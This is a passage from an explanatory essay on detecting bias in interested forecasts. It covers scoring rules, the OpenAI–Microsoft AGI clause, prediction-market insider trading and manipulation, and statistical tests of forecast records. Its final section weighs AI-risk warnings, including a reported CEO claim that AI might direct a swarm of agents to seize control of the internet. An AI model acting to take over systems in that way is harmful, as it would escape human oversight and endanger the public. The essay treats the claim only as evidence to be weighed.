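|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0.15 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The accurate forecast gets the worst of these three scores because it leaves the outcome most uncertain. The forecaster does best by announcing that the bank will certainly fail, which overstates the danger and causes most of it. If she did this to many banks, about 95% would fail and her record would look excellent.

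Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, ensure honest forecasts only if the forecasts do not affect the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that strictly proper rules can fail to deter experts from manipulating the world through their forecasts. It also constructs a simple class of rules that does deter them, in a model that includes audits.

A warning can also prompt action that makes it wrong, and then there may be no accurate forecast to give. Suppose the ministry will repair the dam if its engineer puts the chance of failure above 5%. The true chance is 20% without repairs and 0.1% with them. If he says 20%, the ministry repairs the dam and his figure is much too high. If he says 0.1%, the ministry does nothing and his figure is much too low. An engineer who wanted the best Brier score would say slightly more than 5%. That would get the dam repaired,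 but it isn't the true chance of failure with or without repairs.

The ministry can avoid this problem by asking for two forecasts, one for the dam with repairs and one without. However, only one of them can be tested. If the ministry repairs the dam, nobody will find out whether the engineer's 20% forecast for the unrepaired dam was right, so he could have said 40% without risking his score. The ministry would have to judge that forecast by his evidence.

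### Who decides whether the event has happened

When a forecasted event is vaguely defined, someone may be able to change the answer without changing anything else. On Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, the person who creates a question usually decides the answer. Until recently, a great deal of money depended on a similar decision under a contract between OpenAI and its largest shareholder, Microsoft.

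The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and that Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had created such a system. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could originally decide when that had happened, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration. The software developer Simon Willison also recounts reports of a financial test, under which a system would count as AGI once it could generate about $100 billion in profits. Whether a system passed that test would depend on prices and competition as well as its capabilities.

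| Terms | Who decided whether AGI existed | What depended on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to confirmation by an independent panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Neither the revenue share nor Microsoft's licence |

Under the October 2025 terms, as OpenAI described them, Microsoft's revenue share would last until the panel confirmed AGI. The share was 20%, so confirmation a year earlier would have saved OpenAI about $2 billion for every $10 billion of annual revenue. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. The panel made a self-serving declaration less likely to succeed, but anyone forecasting the date would still have had to predict how it would interpret "most economically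 valuable work".

The two companies removed the clause in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (quoted in Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Someone close to Microsoft told reporters that the company now had its revenue share "without the fear of them triggering the AGI clause". That fear is evidence of a conflict of interest, but it does not show that OpenAI would have falsely declared AGI.

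Readers of an old forecast of when OpenAI would "achieve AGI" should check which contract terms applied at the time. A forecast made before April 2026 may have been partly a forecast of a contract dispute. OpenAI no longer has that stake in its forecasts, though it may still gain in other ways if investors believe AGI is close.

### Insider bets on Maduro and Iran

Someone who cannot change an event may still know that it is coming. If an insider buys contracts at 7p because he knows about a planned military raid, his buying moves the price closer to the event's true probability and gives other people better information. The people who sold him the contracts lose money, and the rising price may also warn the target.

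Shortly before American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, a new Polymarket account bet about $30,000 that he would soon be out of office. It won more than $400,000. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged an American soldier involved in the operation with using classified information to place such bets. An indictment is only an accusation, but it is stronger evidence than suspicious timing because prosecutors have to name a person and explain how he knew.

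Before American and Israeli forces struck Iran at the end of February 2026, several recently opened Polymarket accounts bet that an attack was about to begin. Analysts who traced the accounts put their winnings at around $1 million. The timing justifies an investigation, but it does not prove that the owners had secret information. Newspapers had been discussing a possible attack, and anyone who searches only among the winners will find some remarkable bets. If 2,000 people each made a different bet at 5 cents, and the prices were fair, about 100 of them would collect 20 times their stake by luck. Luck would be a much less likely explanation for a single account that won five unrelated bets at that price, since the chance is about 1 in 3 million.

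Since 2010, American law has forbidden federal employees to use non-public government information to trade in commodity markets. It also allows the regulator to prohibit contracts on war, terrorism and assassination. Dai and colleagues note that it requires every listed contract to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and the regulator's staff reaffirmed in 2026 that this requirement applies to contracts on events.

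An insider can be more dangerous if he has some control over the timing. A soldier who knows about a raid usually can't make it happen, but his commander may be able to delay it by a day with little harm to the mission. If a contract pays only for an attack before midnight on Saturday, that delay can change the result. A contract that covers the whole year would give the commander far less opportunity, for much the same reason that traders found it harder to manipulate Bitcoin contracts that settled on a price averaged over a longer period.

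### How long a manipulated price stays wrong

People can also distort a price without knowing anything about the event or having any influence over it. A dam owner who wanted a reassuring figure could bet that the dam would stand. Many economists have expected other traders to correct such distortions quickly, because correcting them is profitable.

Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long price manipulation lasts in 817 markets on Manifold. They randomly assigned each market to have its price raised by five percentage points, lowered by five, or left alone. The gap between the raised and lowered prices fell from about ten points at first to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

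One possible explanation, from Rasooly and Rozzi's model, is that some traders treat the price as evidence, so when it rises they raise their own estimates and have less reason to push it back. This should happen less often when traders can find another estimate. Prices recovered by 47% within a week if the same question appeared on the forecasting platform Metaculus and by 23% if it did not, although that difference could be due to chance. They recovered by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and by 17% in the others.

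The experiment covered markets that were unusually easy to move. They had 27 traders on average, and the researchers excluded any market in which a five-point change would have cost more than about $2. This also removed many markets with prices near zero, where most disaster contracts would be. In a later experiment with 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, the researchers moved prices by four points at an average cost of about $16. Those prices also recovered only partly over the following week.

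These results are a good reason to distrust small price changes in small markets. If a contract on the dam rose from 2p to 7p, it would pass the ministry's 5% threshold for repairs, and someone might have caused that rise for the price of a meal. The results are much weaker evidence about large markets. In computer simulations by Smart and colleagues, a rich trader with a mistaken or biased view could move the price only temporarily, but the effect was larger and lasted longer when other traders followed the crowd or were slow to learn.

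A large bet does not prove manipulation. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024 and temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. Trump won, and the trader may simply have expected him to.

Decision-makers can also be too suspicious of market prices. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* describes an experiment in which managers could use a market price to make decisions. They used it too little when manipulators were present, and suspecting manipulation led to worse decisions even when there was none. A ministry that sees a sudden price change can check prices in other markets and look for news that might explain the change before deciding to ignore it.

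### Why disaster contracts can have misleading prices

A contract's price can differ from the probability of the event even if every trader is honest and well informed. Some people buy contracts on a disaster as insurance, and they may willingly pay more than the contracts pay out on average.

Take again the shopkeeper who will be poor if the dam fails. She believes that the chance of this is 5%, and an extra pound would be worth three times as much to her after a failure as it would be otherwise. She is considering a contract that costs k and pays £1 if the dam fails. She gains 1 − k if it fails and loses k if it stands, so the highest price worth paying for a small number of contracts is the one at which

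0.05 × 3 × (1 − k) = 0.95 × k.

This gives k = 0.15 ÷ 1.10, or about 0.136. If people like her set the price, it will be close to 14p, and a reader who reads that price as a probability will put the risk at nearly three times its true level.

The reader can work back from the price to a probability, but only by guessing how much more valuable money would be after the disaster. A price of 13.6p implies a probability of 13.6% if money would be worth the same, 7.3% if twice as much, and 3.1% if five times as much.

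For a single dam, the actual distortion would probably be small. A trader in another country who thinks the chance is 5% would gladly sell contracts at 14p, which would push the price down. But a worldwide disaster would make almost everyone poorer, so there might be nobody willing to sell insurance cheaply. The price could instead be too low if buyers feared that the exchange would collapse in the disaster and never pay them.

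The price of a contract that pays out on human extinction has almost no connection with the probability of extinction. Nobody would be alive to collect the winnings, so the contract is worth nothing to anyone who plans to hold it to the end, whether the chance is 1% or 50%. People might still buy it to make a point or hoping to resell it. If they pushed the price to 1p, a trader who thought this too high would have to put up 99p and wait until the deadline to earn a penny, which would take more than 70 years if the contract ran until 2100.

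## Testing a track record for bias

If a forecaster has made many forecasts of the same kind, the ministry can look for bias in the results without knowing his motives. The owner's engineer has never seen this dam fail, but he may have forecast the cost of dozens of repairs, and the ministry can compare those forecasts with the bills.

### The average error and the regression line

The simplest test needs only a list of forecasts and outcomes. In this invented record, two engineers forecast the cost of the same six repairs, in millions of pounds.

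| Repair | Actual cost | Owner's engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Average | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |

The owner's engineer was too low every time, by £1.5 million on average. The standard error of that average (the standard deviation of his errors divided by the square root of their number) is about £0.22 million. His average error is nearly seven standard errors from zero, so bad luck is a poor explanation for it.

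The second engineer's average error is zero, although two of her forecasts were out by £3 million. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 1999) calls the average error the simplest and most widely used measure of bias, but warns that large overestimates and underestimates can cancel each other out.

A regression can find what the average misses. In 1969 the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed fitting a straight line to the record:

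outcome = a + b × forecast.

If a forecaster reports the average outcome she expects and uses her information well, *a* should be close to 0 and *b* close to 1. When she forecasts £8 million, the bills should average £8 million.

To find b for the second engineer, we multiply each forecast's difference from the average forecast by the matching outcome's difference from the average outcome. These products add up to 32. We then divide by the sum of the squared differences of her forecasts from their average, which is 70. So b is 32 ÷ 70, or about 0.46, and a is 7 − 0.46 × 7, or about 3.8. When her forecast is £1 million higher, the bill is on average only about £0.46 million higher. She exaggerates in both directions, putting cheap repairs too low and expensive ones too high.

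For the owner's engineer, b is about 0.91, within one standard error of 1, and a is about 2, so his figures are too low by a roughly constant amount. The usual test is whether a = 0 and b = 1 together, and both engineers clearly fail it.

The ministry can use the fitted lines to correct the next forecasts, as long as the engineers do not change their behaviour in response. If the second engineer forecasts £12 million, the ministry should expect 3.8 + 0.457 × 12, or about £9.3 million. If the owner's engineer has the same information and forecasts £8 million for the same repair, his line also gives about £9.3 million.

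Real records are much noisier, and they often contain less evidence than their length suggests. Marinovic and colleagues examined 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that Business Week published between 1972 and 2004. The forecasts averaged 2.7%, while actual growth averaged 3.2%. If the 1,318 errors were independent, the half-point shortfall would be nine standard errors from zero. But the forecasts covered only 33 years, and the same surprises affected every forecast for a given year. If each year counts once, the shortfall is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

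The same figures imply a slope of about 0.5, so these forecasters exaggerated about as much as the second engineer did. Marinovic and colleagues estimated that the forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, twice the 0.13 that honest forecasters would have given it in the model. This is consistent with forecasters competing for attention, but the researchers acknowledge that overconfidence could also explain it. Their calculation treats the observations as independent, so it probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

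### When an honest forecaster looks biased

Both tests assume that forecasters mind overshooting and undershooting equally. Many have good reasons not to. Suppose a dam keeper must announce the height of the next flood so that the town can prepare, and thinks that peaks of 2, 4 and 6 metres are equally likely. If all errors mattered equally, she would minimise her average squared error by saying 4. But an undershoot floods houses and an overshoot only wastes sandbags, so she counts a squared undershoot three times as heavily. The best single figure, f, then makes

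(f − 2)² + (f − 4)² + 3 × (6 − f)²

as small as possible, which happens at 4.8 metres.

Over many floods, her forecasts will be 0.8 metres too high on average. An investigator who applied the usual tests would call her biased, although she has used her information perfectly and does not want to mislead anyone.

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, asked how unequally a forecaster would have to weight overshoots and undershoots for her observed errors to make sense. When the keeper says 4.8, she overshoots by 2.8 or 0.8 or undershoots by 1.2, each equally often. Her overshoots add up to 3.6 and her undershoots to 1.2, a ratio of 3, which is the weight she gave to undershoots. With squared errors, an investigator who has only her record can therefore recover the weight by dividing the total overshoot by the total undershoot.

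A weight chosen this way can explain almost any average error, so the method needs a further check. If unequal costs fully explain the keeper's errors, the same weight should fit her errors after wet winters, after dry winters, and after she has just made a large mistake. The second engineer fails this check. Her overshoots and undershoots each total £5 million, which suggests equal costs, but no single weight can explain why she undershot only when her forecast was low and overshot only when it was high. The owner's engineer never overshot, so his record implies that he would accept any undershoot to avoid overshooting.

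In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) applied the method to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, an anonymous quarterly survey of economists in the United States. Of the 108 forecasters who had predicted the growth of national output, before adjusting for inflation, at least 20 times, 90 predicted too little growth on average. The Mincer–Zarnowitz test rejected unbiased forecasting for 29 of the 108 at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about five rejections.

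Once the researchers allowed for forecasters minding one direction of error more than the other, the number of rejections fell to about five in most versions of the test. The difference did not have to be large. Most of the estimates implied that forecasters minded an overshoot between one and 2.3 times as much as an undershoot.

This does not show that the forecasters used their information well. Elliott and colleagues warn that the test has little power with records this short, so it would miss many forecasters who used their information poorly. The 108 records also overlap in time, so a few years of unexpectedly high inflation could have made the forecasts in most of them too low.

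The inferred weight also doesn't show why a forecaster treated one kind of error as worse than the other. The keeper's weight of 3 reflects the harm a flood would do to the town. An engineer whose employer punished him for high estimates could produce a record with just as clear a weight, and economists would call his forecasts "rational" too. The method measures the strength of the influence on a forecast, but the ministry still has to find out whether that influence was prudence or an interest.

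Part of the problem is that "your forecast" is vague. The professional survey doesn't specify whether economists should give their average, median or most likely outcome, and an honest person could give any of the three. A ministry that wants the average can ask for it explicitly, and ask separately for a safe figure to plan with. The keeper would then give 4 as the average and 4.8 as the safe figure.

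Investigators can work backwards from probabilities in the same way, with less room for confusion. The weather broadcaster who announced 21% when the chance of rain was 5% stated odds about five times the true odds, which matches the extra weight he gave to missed showers.

### Named and anonymous forecasts

To isolate the effect of a forecaster's interests, an investigator needs to compare forecasts made with the same knowledge but different stakes. If an engineer gives a newspaper one estimate under his name and gives an anonymous survey another on the same day, his knowledge is the same, so the difference probably comes from what he gains or loses by being named.

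Lin's *Anonymous Forecasts* describes something close to this experiment. Some share analysts' research on Thomson Reuters, a financial data service, became anonymous. These analysts then issued less optimistic and more accurate earnings forecasts than analysts who were still named. Hiding analysts' names does not make them more skilful, so error alone is unlikely to explain why named analysts were more optimistic. The effect was stronger for analysts whom readers could not easily identify from other sources.

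The effect was weaker where the analyst's firm already did investment-banking work for the company. Perhaps these firms still wanted optimistic forecasts, and an employer knows who wrote a forecast even when the public doesn't. Anonymity removes several incentives at once, including the fear of offending a company's managers, the hope of fame and the fear of public blame. The experiment therefore shows that signing a forecast affects it, but not which of these incentives matters most.

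Surveys of economists have given less clear results. Marinovic and colleagues compared the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters with a survey that publishes names. If people exaggerate to attract attention, the named forecasts should be more spread out, but the anonymous ones were. This may be because the two surveys had different members, and the researchers suggest matching individuals who took part in both.

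Forecasters often seem to give anonymous surveys the same forecasts they have already prepared for publication. Changing a figure takes effort, and a forecaster may worry that the survey's editor, who knows his name, will notice two different answers. Matching named and anonymous forecasts are therefore poor evidence of honesty, even though a gap between them is good evidence of an interest.

In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont found that older forecasters made bolder and less accurate forecasts, which he attributed to concern for reputation. If he was right, the pattern should disappear when forecasts are anonymous. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) tested this with an anonymous survey and reported results that contradicted his. But the paper also identifies a difference in method between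 that survey and the one Lamont used that could reconcile the results, so anonymity may not be the reason they differ.

### Groups with and without the stake

Stock analysts' earnings forecasts tend to fall during the year, and researchers have mostly attributed this to the analysts' wish to please company managers. Patatoukas, Yezegel and Zeng (2018), in *Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias*, tested this explanation by looking for the same pattern in economic growth forecasts by economists affiliated with the Federal Reserve, who have no company managers to please.

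These forecasts were also revised downward over time, even when the researchers excluded company profits from economic output. Patatoukas and colleagues attribute this to recessions being steeper than recoveries and harder to foresee.

Forecasts can fall over the course of a year, on average, even when no forecaster is trying to please anyone. Suppose the economy grows by 3% in four years out of five and shrinks by 2% in the fifth, and nobody can see a recession coming in January. Economists who forecast the most likely outcome say 3% every January. By December they know the result, so their December forecasts average 2% over the five years, a full point lower.

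A walk-down therefore does not prove that an interest is at work. Analysts' forecasts may still fall partly because of their interests, and the published version of the study, *On the Origins of Forecast Walk-Downs*, says it does not reject that older explanation. It also describes the central bank's economists more cautiously, as "less susceptible to outside pressure", where the earlier version called them free from strategic incentives.

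The Federal Reserve sets interest rates and is accountable for inflation, so its staff may well be more concerned about some errors than others. They may also know more than outsiders. The Dallas Fed cites a large literature arguing that Fed staff forecasts contain information that private forecasts lack. A comparison group should differ from the interested group only in its stake, but this one also differs in its information and its subject.

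Subtracting one group's walk-down from the other's might not isolate the effect of the interest, even if the groups matched perfectly. *The Interactive Role of Difficulty and Incentives in Explaining the Annual Earnings* (2016) proposes that difficulty and incentives reinforce each other, because a hard forecast leaves a wider range of outcomes from which an analyst can justify the optimistic one. If so, an interest could bias hard forecasts considerably even if it hardly affects easy ones. The study concerned company earnings, but if the same holds for catastrophes, which are among the hardest events to forecast, interests could matter a good deal there too.

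Elliott and colleagues made a rougher comparison using a survey that lists forecasters' employers. They tested whether each person's record fitted unbiased forecasting by someone who considers errors in either direction equally bad. At the 10% level, they rejected this for none of six academics, one of 12 forecasters in industry and six of 15 in banking. One rejection in 12 is about what chance would produce, so only the bankers stand out. The difference is in the direction one would expect if academics had less reason to prefer one kind of error, but the researchers call the evidence far from conclusive, and some records contained only about ten forecasts.

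Comparison groups can also provide evidence that a bias does not come from forecasters' interests. Broer and Kohlhas found in *Forecaster Misbehavior* that professional forecasters respond too strongly to new information, which could come from a wish to stand out or from overconfidence. A later version, *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, reports similar patterns among forecasters who do not describe themselves as professional. Someone with no clients has less to gain by standing out, so the finding favours overconfidence as the explanation.

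### One forecaster before and after a change

When a forecaster's stake changes, his forecasts from before and after the change can be compared. Suppose the owner's engineer underestimated repair costs by 20% on average and then moved to a university, where he underestimated them by 5%. The 15-point drop may overstate the effect of the move, because cost forecasting could have improved everywhere. If the average underestimate by engineers who stayed with their employers fell from 20% to 12% over the same years, the move accounts for at most about seven points.

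Even those seven points are open to doubt, because people choose when to move. The engineer may have left because he had come to think the owner's figures were too low, in which case his change of mind caused the change of job. The ministry should check when his forecasts began to rise. If that was a year before he left, the lost salary cannot explain the rise. If he still owns shares in the company or hopes to consult for it, he still has a stake, and the ministry can learn little from forecasts that stayed the same after he left.

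Capistrán (2008), in *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, found that the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were usually too low from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and usually too high from then until mid-1998. Capistrán used the method of Elliott and colleagues to infer the priorities behind these errors. The results suggest that the Fed was more concerned about inflation below its target before Volcker's appointment, and more concerned about inflation above it afterward. Once he allowed for this, the forecasts looked rational.

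A change in what the forecasters wanted could explain the reversal, and it fits the history well, since Volcker set out to bring inflation down. But inflation mostly rose in the first period and fell in the second, so a forecaster who was merely slow to notice would also have been too low and then too high, even if what he wanted never changed. We can't tell from one reversal which explanation is right.

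The table sets out how far each pattern points to an interest.

| Pattern in the record | What else could produce it | How strongly it suggests an interest |
|---|---|---|
| Errors mostly in one direction | Prudence, slow learning, a run of shared surprises | Weakly |
| High forecasts too high and low ones too low | Overconfidence | Weakly |
| Forecasts that fall as the date approaches | Downturns that are hard to foresee | Weakly |
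| Bias only in cases where the forecaster has a stake | Employers who choose sincere enthusiasts, or special knowledge of those cases | Fairly strongly |
| Bias that reverses when the stake reverses | Events that happened to reverse at the same time | Strongly, if it happens repeatedly |
| Bias that shrinks when the forecaster's name disappears | A change in who takes part | Strongly |

These patterns don't reliably distinguish shading from motivated reasoning. Doing so requires evidence of what the forecaster believed, such as private messages or personal investments.

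### How many quiet years it takes

Each of these tests needs a fair number of outcomes, which rare events do not supply. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many dams a 5% chance of failing within ten years, and none fails. If the forecasts were right and the dams independent, the chance of no failures among n dams would be 0.95ⁿ. Investigators usually reject the forecasts if that chance is below 5%. This requires at least 59 dams, because the chance is 5.1% for 58 dams and 4.8% for 59.

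| Stated chance of failure | Dams that must all stand before an investigator can reject it as too high |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

Dividing 3 by the stated probability gives a good approximation. If one dam fails, the number of dams required for a stated probability of 5% rises from 59 to 93.

The dams' outcomes must also be independent. Fifty-nine dams below the same glacier may all stand because the same flood never came, and that is closer to one piece of evidence than to 59. Similarly, if 59 experts each give the same war a 5% chance, there is only one outcome to check their forecasts against. If one forecaster gives war a 5% chance every year, it would take 59 peaceful years to reject that figure as too high, and the world would have changed greatly by then.

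Non-events can only show that a forecast was too high. To show that a 1% forecast is too low, an investigator needs failures. One failure among five dams is enough, because the chance of seeing any would be only 4.9% if the forecast were right. But if the true chance of failure is 5% per dam, the investigator has only a 23% chance of seeing at least one. With 35 dams, the investigator would need two failures, and at that rate would have about an even chance of seeing them.

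Bias from an interest in reassuring people is hard to detect in a track record until a disaster happens. The same is true of bias from an interest in alarming them until a very long time has passed without a disaster. Nobody could ever observe that a forecast of the risk of human extinction was too low.

Investigators who test many forecasters at once will accuse some honest ones by chance. If a ministry tests 100 honest engineers at the 5% level, it should expect about five to fail, so it should treat a failed test as a reason to collect more of that engineer's forecasts.

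### When no record can exist

The ministry has one dam and no failures, so it has to test predictions of something else, such as an earlier milestone. The owner and the council could each predict the seepage readings. Suppose the council's view of the dam implies a 60% chance that seepage will rise by a tenth within a year, and the owner's view implies 20%. If seepage rises by that much, an official who began undecided should become 75% confident in the council's view. If it does not, she should become about 67% confident in the owner's. Either result would shift her view more than ten years of the dam standing, which would move her only to 55%.

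This works only if the disagreement about the dam depends on seepage, so both sides should agree on the milestone before the readings come in. Otherwise the loser can say that seepage never mattered. The link between a short-range milestone and a long-term forecast may also be weaker than it looks. In the follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of long-term risk.

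An unbiased record on milestones does not show that the main forecast is unbiased either. Nobody grants or refuses a licence because of one seepage forecast, so the owner's engineer may forecast seepage honestly and still understate the chance of failure by putting it at 2%. The ministry can therefore ask an independent engineer what chance of failure the owner's seepage forecasts imply. If they imply 8%, the owner should explain the difference.

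The ministry can also check whether an engineer's estimates are consistent with one another. Suppose he tells an insurer that there is a 10% chance of a flood too large for the spillway within ten years, and a 50% chance that such a flood would destroy the dam. Those estimates imply at least a 5% chance that the dam will fail in that period, so he contradicts himself if he tells the ministry that the chance is 2%.

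An inconsistency proves that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which one or why. Even people with no stake contradict themselves about probabilities when the wording of a question changes. Inconsistencies are more suspicious if the figures that matter to the licence are always lower than the other answers imply. Consistent answers prove even less, because an engineer who wants to mislead the ministry can make his answers agree before he replies.

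Conditional forecasts can be checked sooner. The ministry could ask the engineer how high the water will reach if more than 100 millimetres of rain falls in a day. If that much rain falls most winters, he will soon have a track record of predicting how the dam behaves under strain, though still none of predicting its collapse.

It could also ask him to say in advance how he would respond to new evidence. Suppose a diver will inspect the spillway next month. The engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the diver will find a hollow behind the concrete, in which case he would raise his estimate of failure to 11%. If there is no hollow, he would lower it to 1%. These answers fit his present 2%, because

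0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%.

If the diver finds a hollow and the engineer then says 3%, the ministry can see that he has departed from his own stated reasoning without waiting for the dam to fail. He may have a good explanation, such as the hollow being smaller than he had imagined. But if his estimates repeatedly rise less after bad news than he had said they would, and fall by the full amount after good news, he is treating evidence the way the owner would like.

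The ministry can compare a forecaster's successive estimates in a similar way, as long as it allows for the deadline. Suppose the council's engineer says there is a 20% chance that the dam will fail by 2036, and he thinks the risk is the same every year. After five years without a failure, his estimate should fall to about 11%, because only half the period remains. If he still says 20% for the same deadline, he now thinks the dam is about twice as dangerous per year as he did at the start, and he should be able to say what he has learned that changed his mind.

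## Discounting an interested forecast: the case of advanced AI

Many forecasters have no track record worth testing, so readers need another way to decide how much a forecaster's statement should change their minds. They can compare how likely the forecaster would be to make the statement if it were true with how likely the forecaster would be to make it if it were false. The statement is evidence only to the extent that these two likelihoods differ.

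### Updating by the ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI company is close to a certain breakthrough, and the company then announces that it is. If it really is close, it is 90% likely to say so. If it is not, it still wants investors, so it is 60% likely to say so anyway. Out of 100 such cases, the company would be close in 20 and announce it in 18 of them. It would not be close in the other 80, but would announce it in 48. The reader's belief should therefore rise to

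18 ÷ (18 + 48) = 27%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Dividing 90% by 60% gives a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 4, or a 27% chance.

The company's interest affects the calculation through the 60% chance that it would make the announcement even if it were not close. For a company with nothing to gain, that chance might be only 9%, and its announcement would raise the reader's belief to 71%. If a company would make the announcement regardless of the facts, his belief would stay at 20%. Silence can be more informative than an announcement here. The company is 10% likely to say nothing if it is close and 40% likely if it is not, so its silence should lower his belief to 6%.

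Suppose the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the company's newest model has a dangerous fault, and the company then announces the fault and withdraws the model. The announcement is a statement against interest, because the company loses sales if people believe it. Perhaps a company would do this 30% of the time if the fault were real, and 3% of the time if it were not. The ratio of these probabilities is 10, so the reader's belief should rise to 71%, even though most companies with a real fault would have kept quiet. Before using such a high ratio, the reader should check whether the company has a hidden gain. A dam owner who declares his own dam unsafe seems to speak against his interest, but he may hope the ministry will buy it.

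These chances are guesses, so it helps to try several. If the company in the first example had a 30% chance of making its announcement even if it were false, the reader's estimate should be 43%. If that chance were 85%, the estimate should be 21%. A reader who would make the same decision at 21% and at 43% doesn't need a more precise guess.

A common mistake is to discount twice. A reader who reaches 27% and then halves it because the company has shares to sell ends up at about 14%, below his starting estimate. He already allowed for the shares in the 60%, so by halving the result he treats weak evidence for a breakthrough as evidence against one.

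Another mistake is to count allied sources as independent. If ten companies each made the announcement for their own reasons, the reader could multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and reach 94%, but if nine of them were only repeating the first, the reader should stay at 27%. Most cases fall in between. If a second company copies the first 80% of the time and otherwise behaves as the first does, it would support the claim 98% of the time if the claim were true and 92% of the time if it were false. Its support should raise the reader's estimate from 27% to just under 29%.

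### What each party stands to gain

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It had raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that two months earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within six months to a year AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet. The warning combines a claim about ability with a claim about danger, and a reader should weigh them separately. Anthropic plainly gains if investors believe that its models will soon be that capable, so the claim about ability deserves a ratio close to 1. It is much less clear whether the company gains or loses when people believe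 in the danger.

Many employees hold shares too. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), relaying a discussion at the news site TechCrunch, reports that the head of one of Anthropic's alignment teams put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at over 10%. A TechCrunch editor objected that the figure was not based on any calculation. Staff also have a reason to care about the short-term share price, since holders of up to 303 million restricted securities may be able to sell them from December 15, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

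Employees who resign and give up their shares speak against their financial interest. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and said the AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* says he probably gave up millions of dollars. That is strong evidence that he meant it, but weaker evidence that he is right, because a large company employs people with many different opinions. If a company has 5,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of resigning in alarm even when the danger is negligible, the chance that at least one resigns is 92%. A single resignation is therefore weak evidence of danger, but a dozen in one year would be very hard to explain by the normal spread of opinion.

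Safety organisations depend on donors who think the danger is serious, so they would lose money and purpose if people stopped believing in it. But they do not profit from AI sales, and some are openly hostile to the companies. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, leading figures at several of these organisations, including the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accused it of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* replies that these organisations want power for themselves, since they propose strict controls on computer chips and research. The wish for influence is a real stake, although the article is as hostile to them as they are to Anthropic. MIRI would almost certainly warn of disaster this year whether or not the danger had grown, so another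 warning should barely change a reader's estimate of the danger, while an announcement that the danger had fallen would deserve close attention.

Funders of AI safety work can have stakes of their own. Elon Musk agreed to give $10 million to AI safety research after an early conference on the subject in Puerto Rico, and he now runs an AI company that could benefit if campaigners slowed its rivals.

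Independent forecasting groups mostly have a stake in accuracy. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The group made its name with an early date, so its reputation would suffer if progress stalled and gain a great deal if the date proved right. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panels tend to predict later dates, so their reputation would suffer if progress were fast.

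Sceptics have commercial interests too. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says he isn't worried about extinction. Astral Codex Ten points out that he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Investors might be less willing to back it if they expected rivals' language models to reach human-level intelligence first, or governments to restrict AI research. But LeCun was publicly sceptical for years before he founded the company, and a reader who accepts that defence for Amodei has to accept it for LeCun. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia through the AI boom, opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Nvidia sells the chips that companies train AI on, so he would probably have opposed a slowdown whatever he believed about the danger.

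President Trump opposed the slowdown too. A government may have reason to understate the danger if it wants investment, growth and a lead over China, or to exaggerate it if it wants more power over industry. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so its support for a compulsory halt would be a statement against interest.

### The argument that warnings are marketing

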